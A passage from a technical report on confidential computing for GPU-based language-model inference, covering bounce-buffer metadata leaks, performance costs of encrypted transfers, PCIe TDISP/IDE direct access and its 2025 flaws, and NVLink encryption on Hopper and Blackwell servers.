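Shared memory also carries data other than the prompt. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented the most detailed public study of this traffic at the MLSys conference in 2026. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers. To observe the closed-source parts, they loaded a modified OpenSSL library that recorded each encryption. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator could, and used NVIDIA's development kit to decode 1,588 types of command.

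Their server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP and eight 80 GB H100s. Its software did not yet support multiple confidential GPUs in one VM, so they tested a single GPU, with driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15. The eight-GPU VMs in the running example would need a newer configuration, which might behave differently.

They identified six paths. The table separates what they observed from what an attacker might be able to do with it.

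| Path | What it carries | Exposure they observed | Manipulation they consider possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Requests to set up and manage the GPU | Queue pointers, message headers and buffer addresses in plaintext | Reordering, repeating or omitting commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Small pieces of driver data | Transfer time depends on size | None reported |
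| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | Host can see when the GPU logs a fault | None reported |
| Unified memory | Pages that move between CPU and GPU on demand | Queue pointers and completion signals of the setup channel in plaintext | Redirecting SEC2 to other commands, though signatures should stop altered ones |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | Commands and completion signals in plaintext | False completion signals |
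| CUDA | Prompts, weights, GPU programs and their arguments | Unknown | Unknown |

The first path has the most serious exposure. The host can read the queue pointers and each command's header, which contains the command's sequence number, checksum and length in queue elements. From the length, the host can infer the type of command with high accuracy. A table of memory addresses next to the queue is also in plaintext, and the host can recognise the table because it contains its own address.

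Gu and colleagues did not carry out an attack that changes the pointers. They describe per-channel counters for the copy engines but leave open whether the GPU System Processor also counts messages on the command queue. If it does, a repeated or reordered command would fail its tag check, and the host could do little more than cause a crash. They recommend encrypting the headers and pointers as well.

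### Timing and completion signals

To look for timing leaks, Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor during the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because command overhead accounted for most of it, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that times the commands can therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones, although the transfers carry driver data rather than prompts. Handling every request in constant time or adding random delays would hide the difference.

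Prompts leak information in a similar but simpler way. AES-GCM does not hide the length of a message, and the host can see how much ciphertext arrives in the bounce buffer and when. The host can therefore estimate the length of a prompt processed alone and count the tokens in the answer. Batching many users' prompts together makes both harder to infer, and padding transfers to a fixed size would remove most of the remaining leak.

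The unprotected completion signals come from SEC2, which can decrypt data but not encrypt it. The copy engines encrypt their completion signals. None of the 44 listed keys is for messages from SEC2 to the driver, so SEC2's signals cross shared memory in plaintext and the host can change them. A false signal could make the driver treat a block of memory as erased when SEC2 has not erased it. Another program in the same VM might then receive that block with old data still in it. The old data should not reach the next customer, because the GPU wipes its memory when it resets.

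### The path that carries the prompt

Prompts and weights travel over the CUDA path, which Gu and colleagues were least able to examine because NVIDIA has not published the source of the CUDA runtime or the part of the driver that runs inside applications. They intercepted calls to OpenSSL and established that this software uses the application keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They describe their account of which data it encrypts, and how, as a reasoned guess.

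In the probe by Asad and Grunseid, OpenSSL decrypted slightly more data than the GPU sent, which is some evidence that all the bulk data and some control messages arrived encrypted. A byte count cannot show whether small items, such as a GPU program's arguments or launch settings, are also encrypted. These items matter for integrity because a changed argument could make an unaltered program read the wrong data.

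In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that NVIDIA's design "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They demonstrated metadata leaks, but did not recover any prompt from the bounce buffer or show the GPU accepting an altered prompt or altered weights. When they scanned the GPU's control registers from the host in confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values whose meaning NVIDIA has not documented. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

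### Mistakes that encryption cannot correct

The scheme protects only the data that software explicitly encrypts. NVIDIA had to add encryption to an existing driver one path at a time, and the plaintext queue headers show how easily data can be left out. An application can also expose a prompt by writing it unencrypted to a shared page, for example in a debugging log or a buffer for another device. This causes no error, and the model answers as usual.

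The Linux kernel has its own bounce buffer, which makes this mistake more likely. Asad and Grunseid found that the VM uses it for virtual disks and network cards but never for the GPU. The kernel's buffer copies data without encrypting it, so if a program sends plaintext to a virtual disk, the plaintext ends up in shared memory.

Software that checks data in shared memory and then reads it again is also vulnerable, because the host can change the data between the two reads. Suppose the driver reads a message length of 512 bytes from the bounce buffer and confirms that it fits. The host changes the length to 5,000, and the driver reads the field again to decide how much to copy. It then copies too much and overwrites other data in the VM. A tag check has the same weakness if the software verifies the ciphertext in shared memory and then decrypts it from there. Software can avoid the problem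 by copying the message to private memory once and using only that copy. Gu and colleagues observed NVIDIA's driver copying replies from the GPU System Processor this way, and they report no flaw of this type.

The KV cache creates a third risk. When GPU memory fills up, serving software can move part of the cache to CPU memory and fetch it back later. This is safe as long as the cache goes to the VM's private memory, since the copy engine encrypts it on the way and the CPU encrypts it at the destination. If the software writes the cache to disk instead, users have to set up disk encryption themselves because, as Chrapek and colleagues point out, TDX does not protect the file system. Otherwise, the operator can read the cache, which may be enough to reconstruct the prompt.

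Common disk encryption hides the cache's contents but does not detect changes to them. A host could restore an older version of a disk block, and the model would continue from the wrong context. Software that spills caches to disk should authenticate each block together with a version number, or discard the cache and recompute it.

### What staging costs

Without confidential mode, CPUs send data to these GPUs at about 55 GB/s. With it, Tan and colleagues measured 5.8 GB/s on an H100, and Yang and colleagues measured 3.0 GB/s on another H100 system. Confidential transfers are faster on newer systems. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports 10.0 GB/s for an H200 and 11.3 GB/s for a B300. Asad and Grunseid also measured about 10 GB/s on a B200, although another passage in their paper gives 3.5 GB/s.

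Explanations for the limit differ. Yang and colleagues found that one CPU core could encrypt 3.36 GB/s with AES-GCM, just above their transfer rate, and concluded that encryption was the bottleneck. On newer systems, Yin and Wang found that disabling the CPU's widest encryption instructions reduced bandwidth by only 3.4%. They instead attribute the limit to the small pool of secure copy channels available to each CUDA context (a program's session with the GPU). Increasing the number of contexts from one to 24 raised the transfer rate on an RTX PRO 6000 from about 5 to 35 GB/s.

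That increase does not prove their case, because more contexts may just use more cores. Asad and Grunseid found that a single context encrypts on about one core at a time. Either way, adding contexts helps, while adding threads within a context does not. But NVIDIA's 2024 release allowed at most 18 contexts on an H100.

Bandwidth hardly matters for the prompt itself. At the rate that Asad and Grunseid measured for 4 KB transfers, a 1,000-token prompt crosses the buffer in about 30 microseconds. As these measurements show, the slowdown from confidential mode depends on how often a workload moves data through the buffer and whether the GPU has to wait.

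| Source | GPU | Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language model inference | 4 to 8%, less with larger batches |
| Yang and colleagues | H100 | Llama-3 8B, one request, 128 tokens | About 12% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, continuous load | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B, which activates only part of the model per token | 27.6% |
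| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software, 64 requests at once | 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Compressed 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, patched software, up to 32 requests | Below 1% |

The two 2026 papers come from companies that sell confidential computing. The B300 figures are single runs, so small differences between rows mean little. The model in the last row is closest in size to the one in the running example, but that test used one GPU, so it leaves out any overhead from protecting traffic between GPUs.

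### Why ordinary serving software slows down

Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang normally prepare the next step while the tokens from the last one are still being copied back to the CPU. In confidential mode, the copy function does not return until the transfer has finished, even when called asynchronously, so the program has to wait and the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid saw GPU utilization fall from 74% to 57% in the Qwen3-8B test. Moving the wait to a separate thread restored nearly all the lost speed.

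Yin and Wang first tried an easier fix, switching off this overlapping in vLLM. Throughput for the Qwen3.6-27B model rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode. They then tried a separate thread as well, at 512 simultaneous requests, and throughput rose from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without confidential mode. They describe this as recovering up to 92% of the loss, but their figures show that it recovered about half of the loss and reached 92% of the speed without confidential mode.

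The papers attribute the rest of the slowdown to different small operations. Asad and Grunseid found that each program the CPU submits to the GPU adds about 12 microseconds of delay, and that vLLM submits roughly 185 per step. Yin and Wang traced almost all of a 1.56-second slowdown to 1,138 small copies, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. The models, batch sizes and GPUs were different, so both accounts may be right. CUDA graphs reduce the submission delay by bundling many submissions into one. The delay from small copies is harder to remove. When Yin and Wang combined some of the copies, they saved only about 1 millisecond per token out of roughly 30, and reusing buffers brought no real gain. Of the changes they tried, only the new scheduling made a large difference.

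Large transfers slow inference when they happen while users are waiting. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), one H100 alternated between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because loading each model took longer with encryption. Yin and Wang had vLLM restore 1.1 GiB of KV cache from CPU memory for each request. On the B300, the time to the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and switching off overlapped scheduling reduced it to 413.

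They also cut the loading time of GPT-OSS-120B from 287 to 8.4 seconds by spreading the work over several contexts prepared in advance. Confidential mode probably caused only part of the original delay, because the model's 59 GiB would transfer in under six seconds at the measured 11.3 GB/s. They don't report a loading time without confidential mode.

Some programs rely on unified memory, which moves pages to the GPU when it first needs them. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPU programs that used unified memory in confidential mode took on average 189 times as long as programs that used neither. A confidential service should therefore copy its data explicitly.

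### Encrypting data before the GPU needs it

Tan and colleagues built PipeLLM for models and caches that do not fit in GPU memory. They ran OPT-66B, whose weights take up 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory, so the software had to keep fetching layers from the CPU. Confidential mode reduced throughput by up to 88.2%, largely because the GPU sat idle while the CPU encrypted the next layer.

PipeLLM encrypts that layer while the GPU is still working on the current one. Let *E* be the time one core needs to encrypt a block, *X* the transfer time and *C* the GPU's computing time. If nothing overlaps, each block takes *E* + *X* + *C*. With full overlap and *k* cores sharing the encryption, the time per block approaches

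max(*E*/*k*, *X*, *C*).

For instance, with *E* = 6, *X* = 1 and *C* = 4 milliseconds, a block takes 11 milliseconds without overlap. With two cores and full overlap, it takes 4 milliseconds, and encryption adds no delay.

PipeLLM must predict which block comes next. Serving software is predictable enough for this because it loads layers in a fixed order and usually swaps caches by a simple rule, such as oldest first. A wrong guess creates extra work because each block is encrypted for a specific counter value. Suppose PipeLLM has encrypted blocks A, B and C for counter values 8, 9 and 10, but B is needed first. The GPU's counter is at 8, so B's ciphertext would fail the tag check. PipeLLM can rearrange the requests or send an empty transfer to use up value 8. Otherwise it has to encrypt the blocks again.

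Encrypting again also reintroduces the risk of repeated nonces. If PipeLLM discards A's ciphertext and reuses value 8 for another block, the host must never see both ciphertexts. Any system that encrypts data in advance must therefore keep the ciphertexts in private memory until it is certain to send them.

PipeLLM kept the loss of throughput below 19.6% for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters. The running example has less to gain because its eight GPUs can hold the weights several times over, so only spilled caches would cross the buffer in bulk. Tan and colleagues found similar performance with and without confidential mode at low request rates, when vLLM did not need to swap caches. For this service, keeping caches in GPU memory and fixing the scheduling would probably help more than encrypting in advance.

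## Direct encrypted access between the VM and the GPU

The bounce buffer exists because the CPU blocks every device from accessing the confidential VM's private memory. If the CPU could distinguish a trustworthy GPU from a malicious device, it could allow that GPU to access the memory directly. Hardware at both ends of the PCIe link would encrypt the traffic, and the VM's software would no longer have to encrypt and copy each block.

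PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, has two standards for direct encrypted access between a VM and a GPU. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) protects the link, and TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) sets the rules for admitting a device into a VM's trusted environment. On the CPU side, Intel implements them as TDX Connect and AMD as SEV-TIO.

### From authentication to the first transfer

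Two security managers carry out the procedure, one in the CPU and one in the GPU. On Intel, the CPU's manager is the TDX module. On AMD, it is the secure processor that also signs attestation reports. They assign a device interface to the VM, which can be a whole GPU or a slice of one that appears as a separate device. Intel (2025), in its architecture specification for TDX Connect, describes these steps:

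1. The two managers open an SPDM session, and the GPU presents its certificates and measurements. The hypervisor carries the messages but cannot read them, because the managers encrypt them with AES-256-GCM.
2. The managers use this session to set up the IDE keys. The GPU and the CPU's root port, where the PCIe link enters the processor, can now encrypt and authenticate their packets.
3. The hypervisor configures the interface and asks the CPU's manager to lock it.
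4. The GPU's manager issues an interface report that describes the locked configuration. The hypervisor delivers the report to the VM, and the CPU's manager ensures that nobody has altered it.
5. The VM checks the GPU's identity, measurements and configuration. If it accepts the GPU, the CPU's manager opens private memory to the interface and tells the GPU to start.
6. From then on, the IOMMU, the unit that translates the memory addresses devices use, checks every request from the GPU.

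In the running example, each VM has eight GPUs and would have to accept at least eight interfaces.

IDE can encrypt each hop separately, in which case every switch along the way decrypts the data. TDX Connect uses IDE's end-to-end form, so the user does not have to trust the switches. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that a switch between the CPU and the GPU must still be able to pass IDE traffic through. An older switch can therefore rule out direct access even if both chips support it.

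The lock in step 3 prevents the hypervisor from showing the VM a safe configuration and changing it afterwards. The GPU enforces the lock by keeping each interface in one of four states.

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The hypervisor can change the configuration, and the GPU rejects the VM's trusted requests |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | The VM can inspect the configuration, and any change leads to ERROR |
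| RUN | The VM and the GPU exchange confidential data |
| ERROR | The GPU must not reveal the VM's data and rejects its requests |

A hostile hypervisor can force an interface into ERROR, but this only causes a denial of service. When the VM releases a GPU normally, the CPU's manager signals the GPU to stop and to finish or discard all outstanding packets.

A VM controls a GPU by writing to its registers, which appear to the VM as memory addresses. A hypervisor that mapped those addresses to something else could intercept the VM's commands. Under SEV-TIO, the VM therefore checks the addresses against the interface report before using them (AMD, 2023).

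### How Intel and AMD check memory requests

SEV-TIO builds on a table that AMD already uses to record the owner of every page of memory. A second table, the Secure Device Table, records which VM each device interface belongs to. The secure processor fills in this table, and the hypervisor cannot write to it. When interface *d* requests private page *p*, the IOMMU looks up both and allows access only if

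VM(*d*) = owner(*p*).

Checks on device memory access stop a GPU assigned to one VM from reading another VM's private pages, even if the hypervisor gives the GPU their addresses. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a 2026 primer, calls this a confused deputy attack, because the hypervisor uses a device to reach memory it cannot read itself.

Intel keeps separate page tables for trusted devices. Once the hypervisor has enabled TDX Connect for an IOMMU, only the TDX module can write to the registers that control these tables. Gu and colleagues add that each trusted packet carries a marker, the T-bit, which distinguishes it from the same GPU's ordinary traffic.

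| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO |
|---|---|---|
| CPU's security manager | TDX module, software in a protected CPU mode | Firmware on a separate secure processor |
| Check on the GPU's memory requests | Page tables that the TDX module manages | Secure Device Table and page ownership table |
| Protection of the GPU's registers | TDX module controls how they map into the VM | Secure processor marks their pages as validated, and a later change by the hypervisor causes an exception |

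AMD also requires the VM to communicate with the IOMMU directly. The IOMMU caches address translations, so a GPU could keep using a page after the VM has withdrawn it. The VM must be able to clear that cache without relying on the hypervisor.

Neither design adds another company to trust, since the user already relies on the TDX module or AMD's firmware to isolate the VM. But both designs add code to these components. AMD's 2023 paper describes a design and doesn't report tests of a finished product.

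### What the host can still see

With direct access, the 1,000-token prompt from the earlier example stays in private memory until the GPU requests it. The IOMMU approves the request, the memory controller decrypts the data, and the root port encrypts it again for the link. The host never stores the ciphertext in its own memory.

NVIDIA's driver leaves command queues and completion signals unencrypted in shared memory. The larger security benefit of direct access is that a driver could move them to private memory, where the host cannot read or change them. Someone with a bus analyzer could still observe the timing of packets and the routing information that switches need.

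Direct access also lets a GPU with compromised firmware do more damage. It might read other users' prompts or the VM's private keys, whereas a GPU that uses a bounce buffer receives only what the VM sends it. AMD's design lets the VM supply its own page tables for the GPU, so the VM can restrict the GPU to the pages it needs. It would be sensible to do so and to keep the private key for the user's connection outside those pages.

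### What changes for binding

On a Hopper server, software in the VM links the GPU to the CPU quote, because the driver negotiates the session keys. With TDISP, the CPU's security manager holds the SPDM session and records which interface it has assigned to which VM. According to a commit message in the Linux kernel, the only reason for this manager, rather than an ordinary host driver, to install the IDE keys is that the VM can later ask it to certify the device.

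This would stop the operator who borrows reports from GPUs in another rack. The hypervisor could forward the SPDM messages to a genuine GPU elsewhere, but that GPU would then hold the IDE keys. The unprotected GPU in the server could not decrypt the VM's data or send packets that the root port would accept.

The remote user does not see the manager's record, however. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the CPU's attestation report indicates whether Trusted I/O is present. This tells the user nothing about which GPU the VM accepted, and neither does a TDX quote by itself. The user therefore still needs several pieces of evidence:

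| What the user needs to know | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Whether the VM checks a GPU before accepting it | Measurements of the VM's software in the CPU quote |
| Which GPUs it accepted, and with what firmware | The GPUs' certificates and measurements |
| How the hypervisor configured them | The interface reports |
| Whether the CPU enforces the assignment correctly | The TDX module's hash or AMD's firmware version |

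The VM can hash the GPU evidence and interface reports into the report data field, as in the construction with *G*. The user still relies on the VM's measured software to include the right ones, but honest software can now get reliable information about its GPUs from the CPU and no longer depends on the driver's key exchange.

The GPU's measurements may be older than the client's nonce, because the managers can open their session long before a client connects. Intel's specification provides for collecting the measurements again, which a service could do at regular intervals. None of this helps if an attacker can forge the CPU quote, as in *TEE.fail*.

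### Three flaws in IDE

In December 2025, PCI-SIG disclosed three flaws that Intel employees had found in the IDE specification. IDE uses AES-GCM and is meant to detect replayed packets, but the specification's rules for order and reuse had gaps. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) describe the possible consequences.

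| Flaw | What can happen | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | A receiver misses a forbidden change in the order of packets and processes old data | Order |
| CVE-2025-9613 | A request times out, a new request reuses its number, and the receiver accepts the wrong reply | Matching of replies to requests |
| CVE-2025-9614 | A delayed write from an earlier assignment takes effect after the device has moved to another VM | Freshness between assignments |

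PCIe lets some packets overtake others, so a receiver has to check whether any reordering is permitted. CVE-2025-9612 arises because such a check is missing. CVE-2025-9613 involves reuse of a tag, the number PCIe uses to match a reply to its request. This tag is unrelated to the AES-GCM authentication tag. After a tag is reused, a late reply to the earlier request can be authentic and still be matched to the new one.

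None of these requires an attacker to break the encryption. In the running example, a GPU might compute with an old block of data instead of the current one, and the model would produce output as usual. The CERT Coordination Center warns that operating systems and applications may not detect the problem, because IDE works below them.

Sources differ slightly on the access an attacker needs. The CERT Coordination Center describes physical or low-level access to the PCIe interface, and AMD describes local or physical attackers. Intel's security advisory (2025) describes a highly complex attack by someone with privileged control of the host's software. Intel and AMD both rate each flaw at 1.8 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs high privileges. A hostile operator already has those privileges, so the flaws are more serious for confidential computing than the score suggests, though still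 difficult to exploit.

PCI-SIG responded with an erratum for PCIe 6.0 and a draft change called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement". The change is due to appear in versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard, and manufacturers can also apply it to 5.x systems. Existing products need new firmware or hardware. Intel published guidance for each flaw. For CVE-2025-9614, it also recommended the first production release of TDX Connect, which it expected with version 2.1 of the TDX module. AMD listed its EPYC 9005 processors as possibly affected and promised more details.

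The CERT Coordination Center lists NVIDIA as unaffected, without an explanation from the company. A server with NVIDIA GPUs may still be affected, because the other end of the link is in an Intel or AMD processor. A service that uses bounce buffers does not depend on IDE, since the VM and the GPU authenticate and count their messages themselves.

### What is available

Direct access needs support in the CPU, the GPU, any switch between them, and the software on both the host and the VM. CPU support is the most advanced. Intel has announced hardware support in its Xeon 6 processors with Performance-cores, and *AMD SEV-SNP* describes Trusted I/O as a feature of current AMD processors.

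Linux is adding support in stages. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, brought the first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, according to Gu and colleagues. VMs still could not accept a device. That month, *coco/sev-guest* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) proposed a way for AMD VMs to do so by locking an interface, retrieving its report and accepting it. For Intel, *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) proposed link encryption in March and aimed for version 7.1, a schedule Xu called "quite aggressive". Intel's description of the interface between the VM and the hypervisor was still a draft in February.

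NVIDIA's software has continued to stage data in a bounce buffer. Its August 2025 release notes for driver 580 describe one in every supported confidential mode, and Gu and colleagues found the same in the notes for driver 590, for both Hopper and Blackwell. In May 2026, Yin and Wang measured staged transfers on a B300 with driver 595.58.03 and left TDISP for future work.

In *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, Ferron-Jones and Middleton, from Intel and NVIDIA, present bounce buffers as the solution for today. They report production use at Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Oracle, and expect TDX Connect to follow as the software matures. In October 2026, *CVM-Store*, a paper on a storage system for confidential VMs, still described TDISP as not widely available commercially. An operator planning a service now should therefore plan to use bounce buffers unless a supplier can show that the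 whole chain for direct access works.

### How much speed there is to gain

Yin and Wang did not test direct access, but their B300 measurements give a rough upper limit on the gain. Direct access could raise the transfer rate from about 11 GB/s to at most 55 GB/s, the rate without confidential mode. The actual rate would probably be lower because IDE uses some of the link's capacity for its own data.

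Transferring a GPU's 17.5 GB share of the 70-billion-parameter model's weights would take at best 0.3 seconds instead of about 1.6. Restoring 1.1 GiB of KV cache would take about 21 milliseconds instead of 105.

Small copies could be faster with direct encrypted access because the VM would not have to set up encryption for each one. In Yin and Wang's test, a 32-byte copy from the GPU took 40 microseconds in confidential mode and 17 without it. If a 500-token answer needs one such copy per token, direct access could save about 12 milliseconds. Serving software that makes many more copies per token could save more.

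Confidential mode already slows a well-tuned service only modestly. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B300 server with driver 595.71.05, released in April 2026. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, with the largest loss at 128 simultaneous requests and 1,024-token prompts. NVIDIA attributes the loss to slower submission of work to the GPU, which is often the larger factor, and to reduced transfer bandwidth. Direct access would recover at most a few percent for such a service, but could recover much more for services that constantly swap models or caches.

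### Choosing a mode and confirming it

If the running example uses H100s, the operator should use the bounce buffer, which is the mode NVIDIA documents for them. For newer servers, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and confidential mode. Direct access makes sense once the matrix lists it for the exact GPU, the CPU's manufacturer supports it in production, and both ends of the link have the IDE fixes. Until then, the bounce buffer is the better choice because it has been tested more, although it is slower.

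A speed test alone can't confirm the mode. A transfer rate near 55 GB/s could mean that direct access works, or that confidential mode is off and the data is unprotected. The OpenSSL probe that Asad and Grunseid used to count decrypted bytes has the same ambiguity, because a count near zero shows that the VM's software isn't decrypting bulk data but doesn't show that the hardware is decrypting it instead.

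| Mode | GPU report | Bulk data that OpenSSL handles | Rate on a B300 | Interface state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Confidential mode off | None | About 55 GB/s | Not in RUN |
| Bounce buffer | Confidential mode on | All | About 11 GB/s | RUN not required |
| Direct access | Confidential mode on | Little or none expected | Not yet measured | RUN |

The VM should get the interface's state from the CPU's security manager, because the hypervisor could report it falsely. The Trusted I/O flag in AMD's report is not enough either, because a platform can support Trusted I/O while its GPU still uses a bounce buffer.

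The most dangerous mistake would be for the driver to turn off software encryption for direct access while its buffers are still in shared memory. The host could then read every prompt while the GPU continued to work normally. The driver should keep software encryption on until the VM has accepted the GPU, the interface is in RUN, and the buffers are in private memory. If any of these conditions later fails, the driver should stop transfers or return to the encrypted bounce buffer.

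## Links between GPUs in one server

Bounce buffers and direct access protect data moving between the VM and a GPU. In the running example, far more data moves between GPUs over NVLink, where neither method applies.

### Why the GPUs exchange partial results

The eight GPUs in each server share every layer of the model, a method called tensor parallelism. For each step, GPU number *i* holds a slice *W*ᵢ of the weights, multiplies it by the matching slice *x*ᵢ of the input, and gets a partial result *p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*W*ᵢ. The output of the step is the sum

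*s* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₈.

No GPU can compute *s* alone, so the GPUs combine their partial results over NVLink until each has the full sum. This operation is called an all-reduce. The next step cannot start until the sum is ready.

A layer normally needs two of these exchanges, one after the attention step, which relates each token to the earlier ones, and one after the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. One pass through an 80-layer model therefore takes 160 exchanges.

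If the model represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, as Llama's 70-billion-parameter models do, each GPU processing a 1,000-token prompt contributes 16.4 MB to every exchange, or 2.6 GB over all 160 exchanges. The same prompt crossed PCIe as about 4 KB. A 500-token answer takes 500 passes, or 80,000 exchanges.

The GPUs compute partial results from the prompt, although these results do not look like text. If the model's weights are public, an eavesdropper can run the model on candidate tokens and see which ones reproduce the recorded values. Sending partial results unencrypted over NVLink should therefore be treated like sending the prompt unencrypted.

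### What an altered partial result does

If someone changes *p*₃ to *p*₃ + *δ* on its way to the other GPUs, those GPUs compute *s* + *δ* instead of *s*. Every later layer works from the wrong sum. The GPUs also store values derived from it in the KV cache, so the error affects later tokens.

A careless change to the data would probably be obvious. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the model would produce nonsense. A small, deliberate change is more dangerous because the output can still read fluently. If the model's final scores are 8.2 for "safe" and 8.0 for "unsafe", adding 0.3 to the second score reverses the answer.

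Attestation would not reveal this tampering, because the measured firmware, configuration and software have not changed. The PCIe tags would not reveal it either, because the GPU correctly encrypts the wrong token and the VM accepts it. Ordinary error-checking codes catch accidental corruption, but they use no key, so an attacker can recompute them. The link between the GPUs therefore needs its own authentication tags and replay protection.

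### Plaintext on Hopper

Hopper's confidential mode was designed for single GPUs. It blocks other GPUs from reading protected memory over NVLink, so two GPUs that want to share confidential data have to go through the unprotected part of their memory:

1. The sending GPU's copy engine encrypts the partial result and writes the ciphertext to unprotected GPU memory.
2. The ciphertext crosses NVLink to the other GPU's unprotected memory.
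3. The receiving GPU's copy engine decrypts it into protected memory.

This treats NVLink like the bounce buffer. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* explains that sending data through the copy engines adds latency and constraints, which would apply to all 160 exchanges in every pass. NVIDIA instead created a separate mode, Protected PCIe, which still encrypts traffic between the VM and the GPUs but treats NVLink as trusted and leaves the data there in plaintext.

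An operator deploying the running example on H100s has little choice. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the ordinary confidential mode allows only one GPU per VM and no GPU-to-GPU traffic. Protected PCIe requires an air-cooled server whose eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips all belong to one VM, and it doesn't support key rotation for PCIe traffic.

Giving the whole group to one VM keeps other customers' GPUs off the links, but it does not protect the data from someone with physical access. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink and calls the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". It adds that the attacker would need a rare protocol analyzer and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the user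 to notice.

These obstacles may not last, since *TEE.fail* made tapping DDR5 memory far cheaper than earlier work suggested. DDR5 was an easier target, though, because it is a public standard and its modules plug into sockets where an attacker can insert a device. Protected PCIe seems acceptable at a provider with strong physical security, but a poor choice for hardware in an unknown location.

The mode is also easy to misread in monitoring tools. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) shows that on a correctly configured Hopper server, NVIDIA's status command lists the confidential computing state as "OFF" and, on a separate line, the multi-GPU mode as "Protected PCIe". A script that checks only the confidential computing state would reject this server. If the operator then removed the check to get the service running, the script would also accept GPUs with no protection.

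### Encryption on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, cryptographic circuits in NVLink work at close to the speed of the link, so the data doesn't have to pass through the copy engines.

Software support came later than the hardware. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still limited Blackwell to one GPU per confidential VM. One participant in the forum thread had tried eight GPUs and found that NVLink did not appear in the VM. Someone later reported in the same thread that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590. By April 2026, Nertney listed multi-GPU B200 servers as a supported configuration.

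| Mode | GPUs in the group | VM to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, confidential mode | 1 | Encrypted | Not supported |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8, with 4 switches | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

### What NVIDIA leaves unexplained

NVIDIA's public documents do not explain how Blackwell GPUs establish their NVLink keys. The driver might create the keys and send them to each GPU over its SPDM session, or the GPUs might negotiate keys with one another. If all eight GPUs in a server shared one key, any GPU could forge a message from any other, and all eight would have to avoid reusing one another's encryption nonces. Using a separate key for each pair and direction would let each GPU identify which GPU sent a message, but would require 56 keys.

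On Hopper, Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's program for setting up the NVLink network, runs inside the confidential VM. For Blackwell, Nertney's instructions install it on the host, although they also allow it to run in a VM. If it handled the keys while running on the host, a hostile operator could read them. NVIDIA presumably avoided this, but a model owner should ask for confirmation.

The documents are also unclear about integrity and replay protection on NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's GPUs use AES-GCM on all paths in and out. If that included NVLink, its traffic would carry authentication tags. But they also say that NVLink is unencrypted in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, so the statement cannot apply to every path. Their explanation of tags and counters covers data passing between the VM and the GPU.

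A tag without a counter would not prevent replay. An attacker could record the partial result from layer 12 for one token and replay it for the next. The replayed result would have the right size and a valid tag, so the model would continue from the wrong values. Until NVIDIA documents tags and counters for NVLink, a cautious relying party should assume that Blackwell keeps this traffic secret but treat its integrity as unproven.

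Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on their B200s blocks NVSwitch multicast, in which the switch copies data to several GPUs. This is weak evidence that the data is encrypted all the way from GPU to GPU. A switch that cannot read the data might be unable to multicast it, but Protected PCIe on Hopper also lacks multicast, even though its NVLink traffic is in plaintext.

Rubin extends the protection from a server to a rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced at CES in 2026, encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including NVLink. NVIDIA also makes the CPUs, so users would no longer have CPU evidence signed by a different manufacturer. A full rack would produce at least 108 pieces of evidence, not counting any from switches. NVIDIA has not published how the GPUs in a rack agree on keys or how the rack is divided between customers.

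### Attesting the whole group

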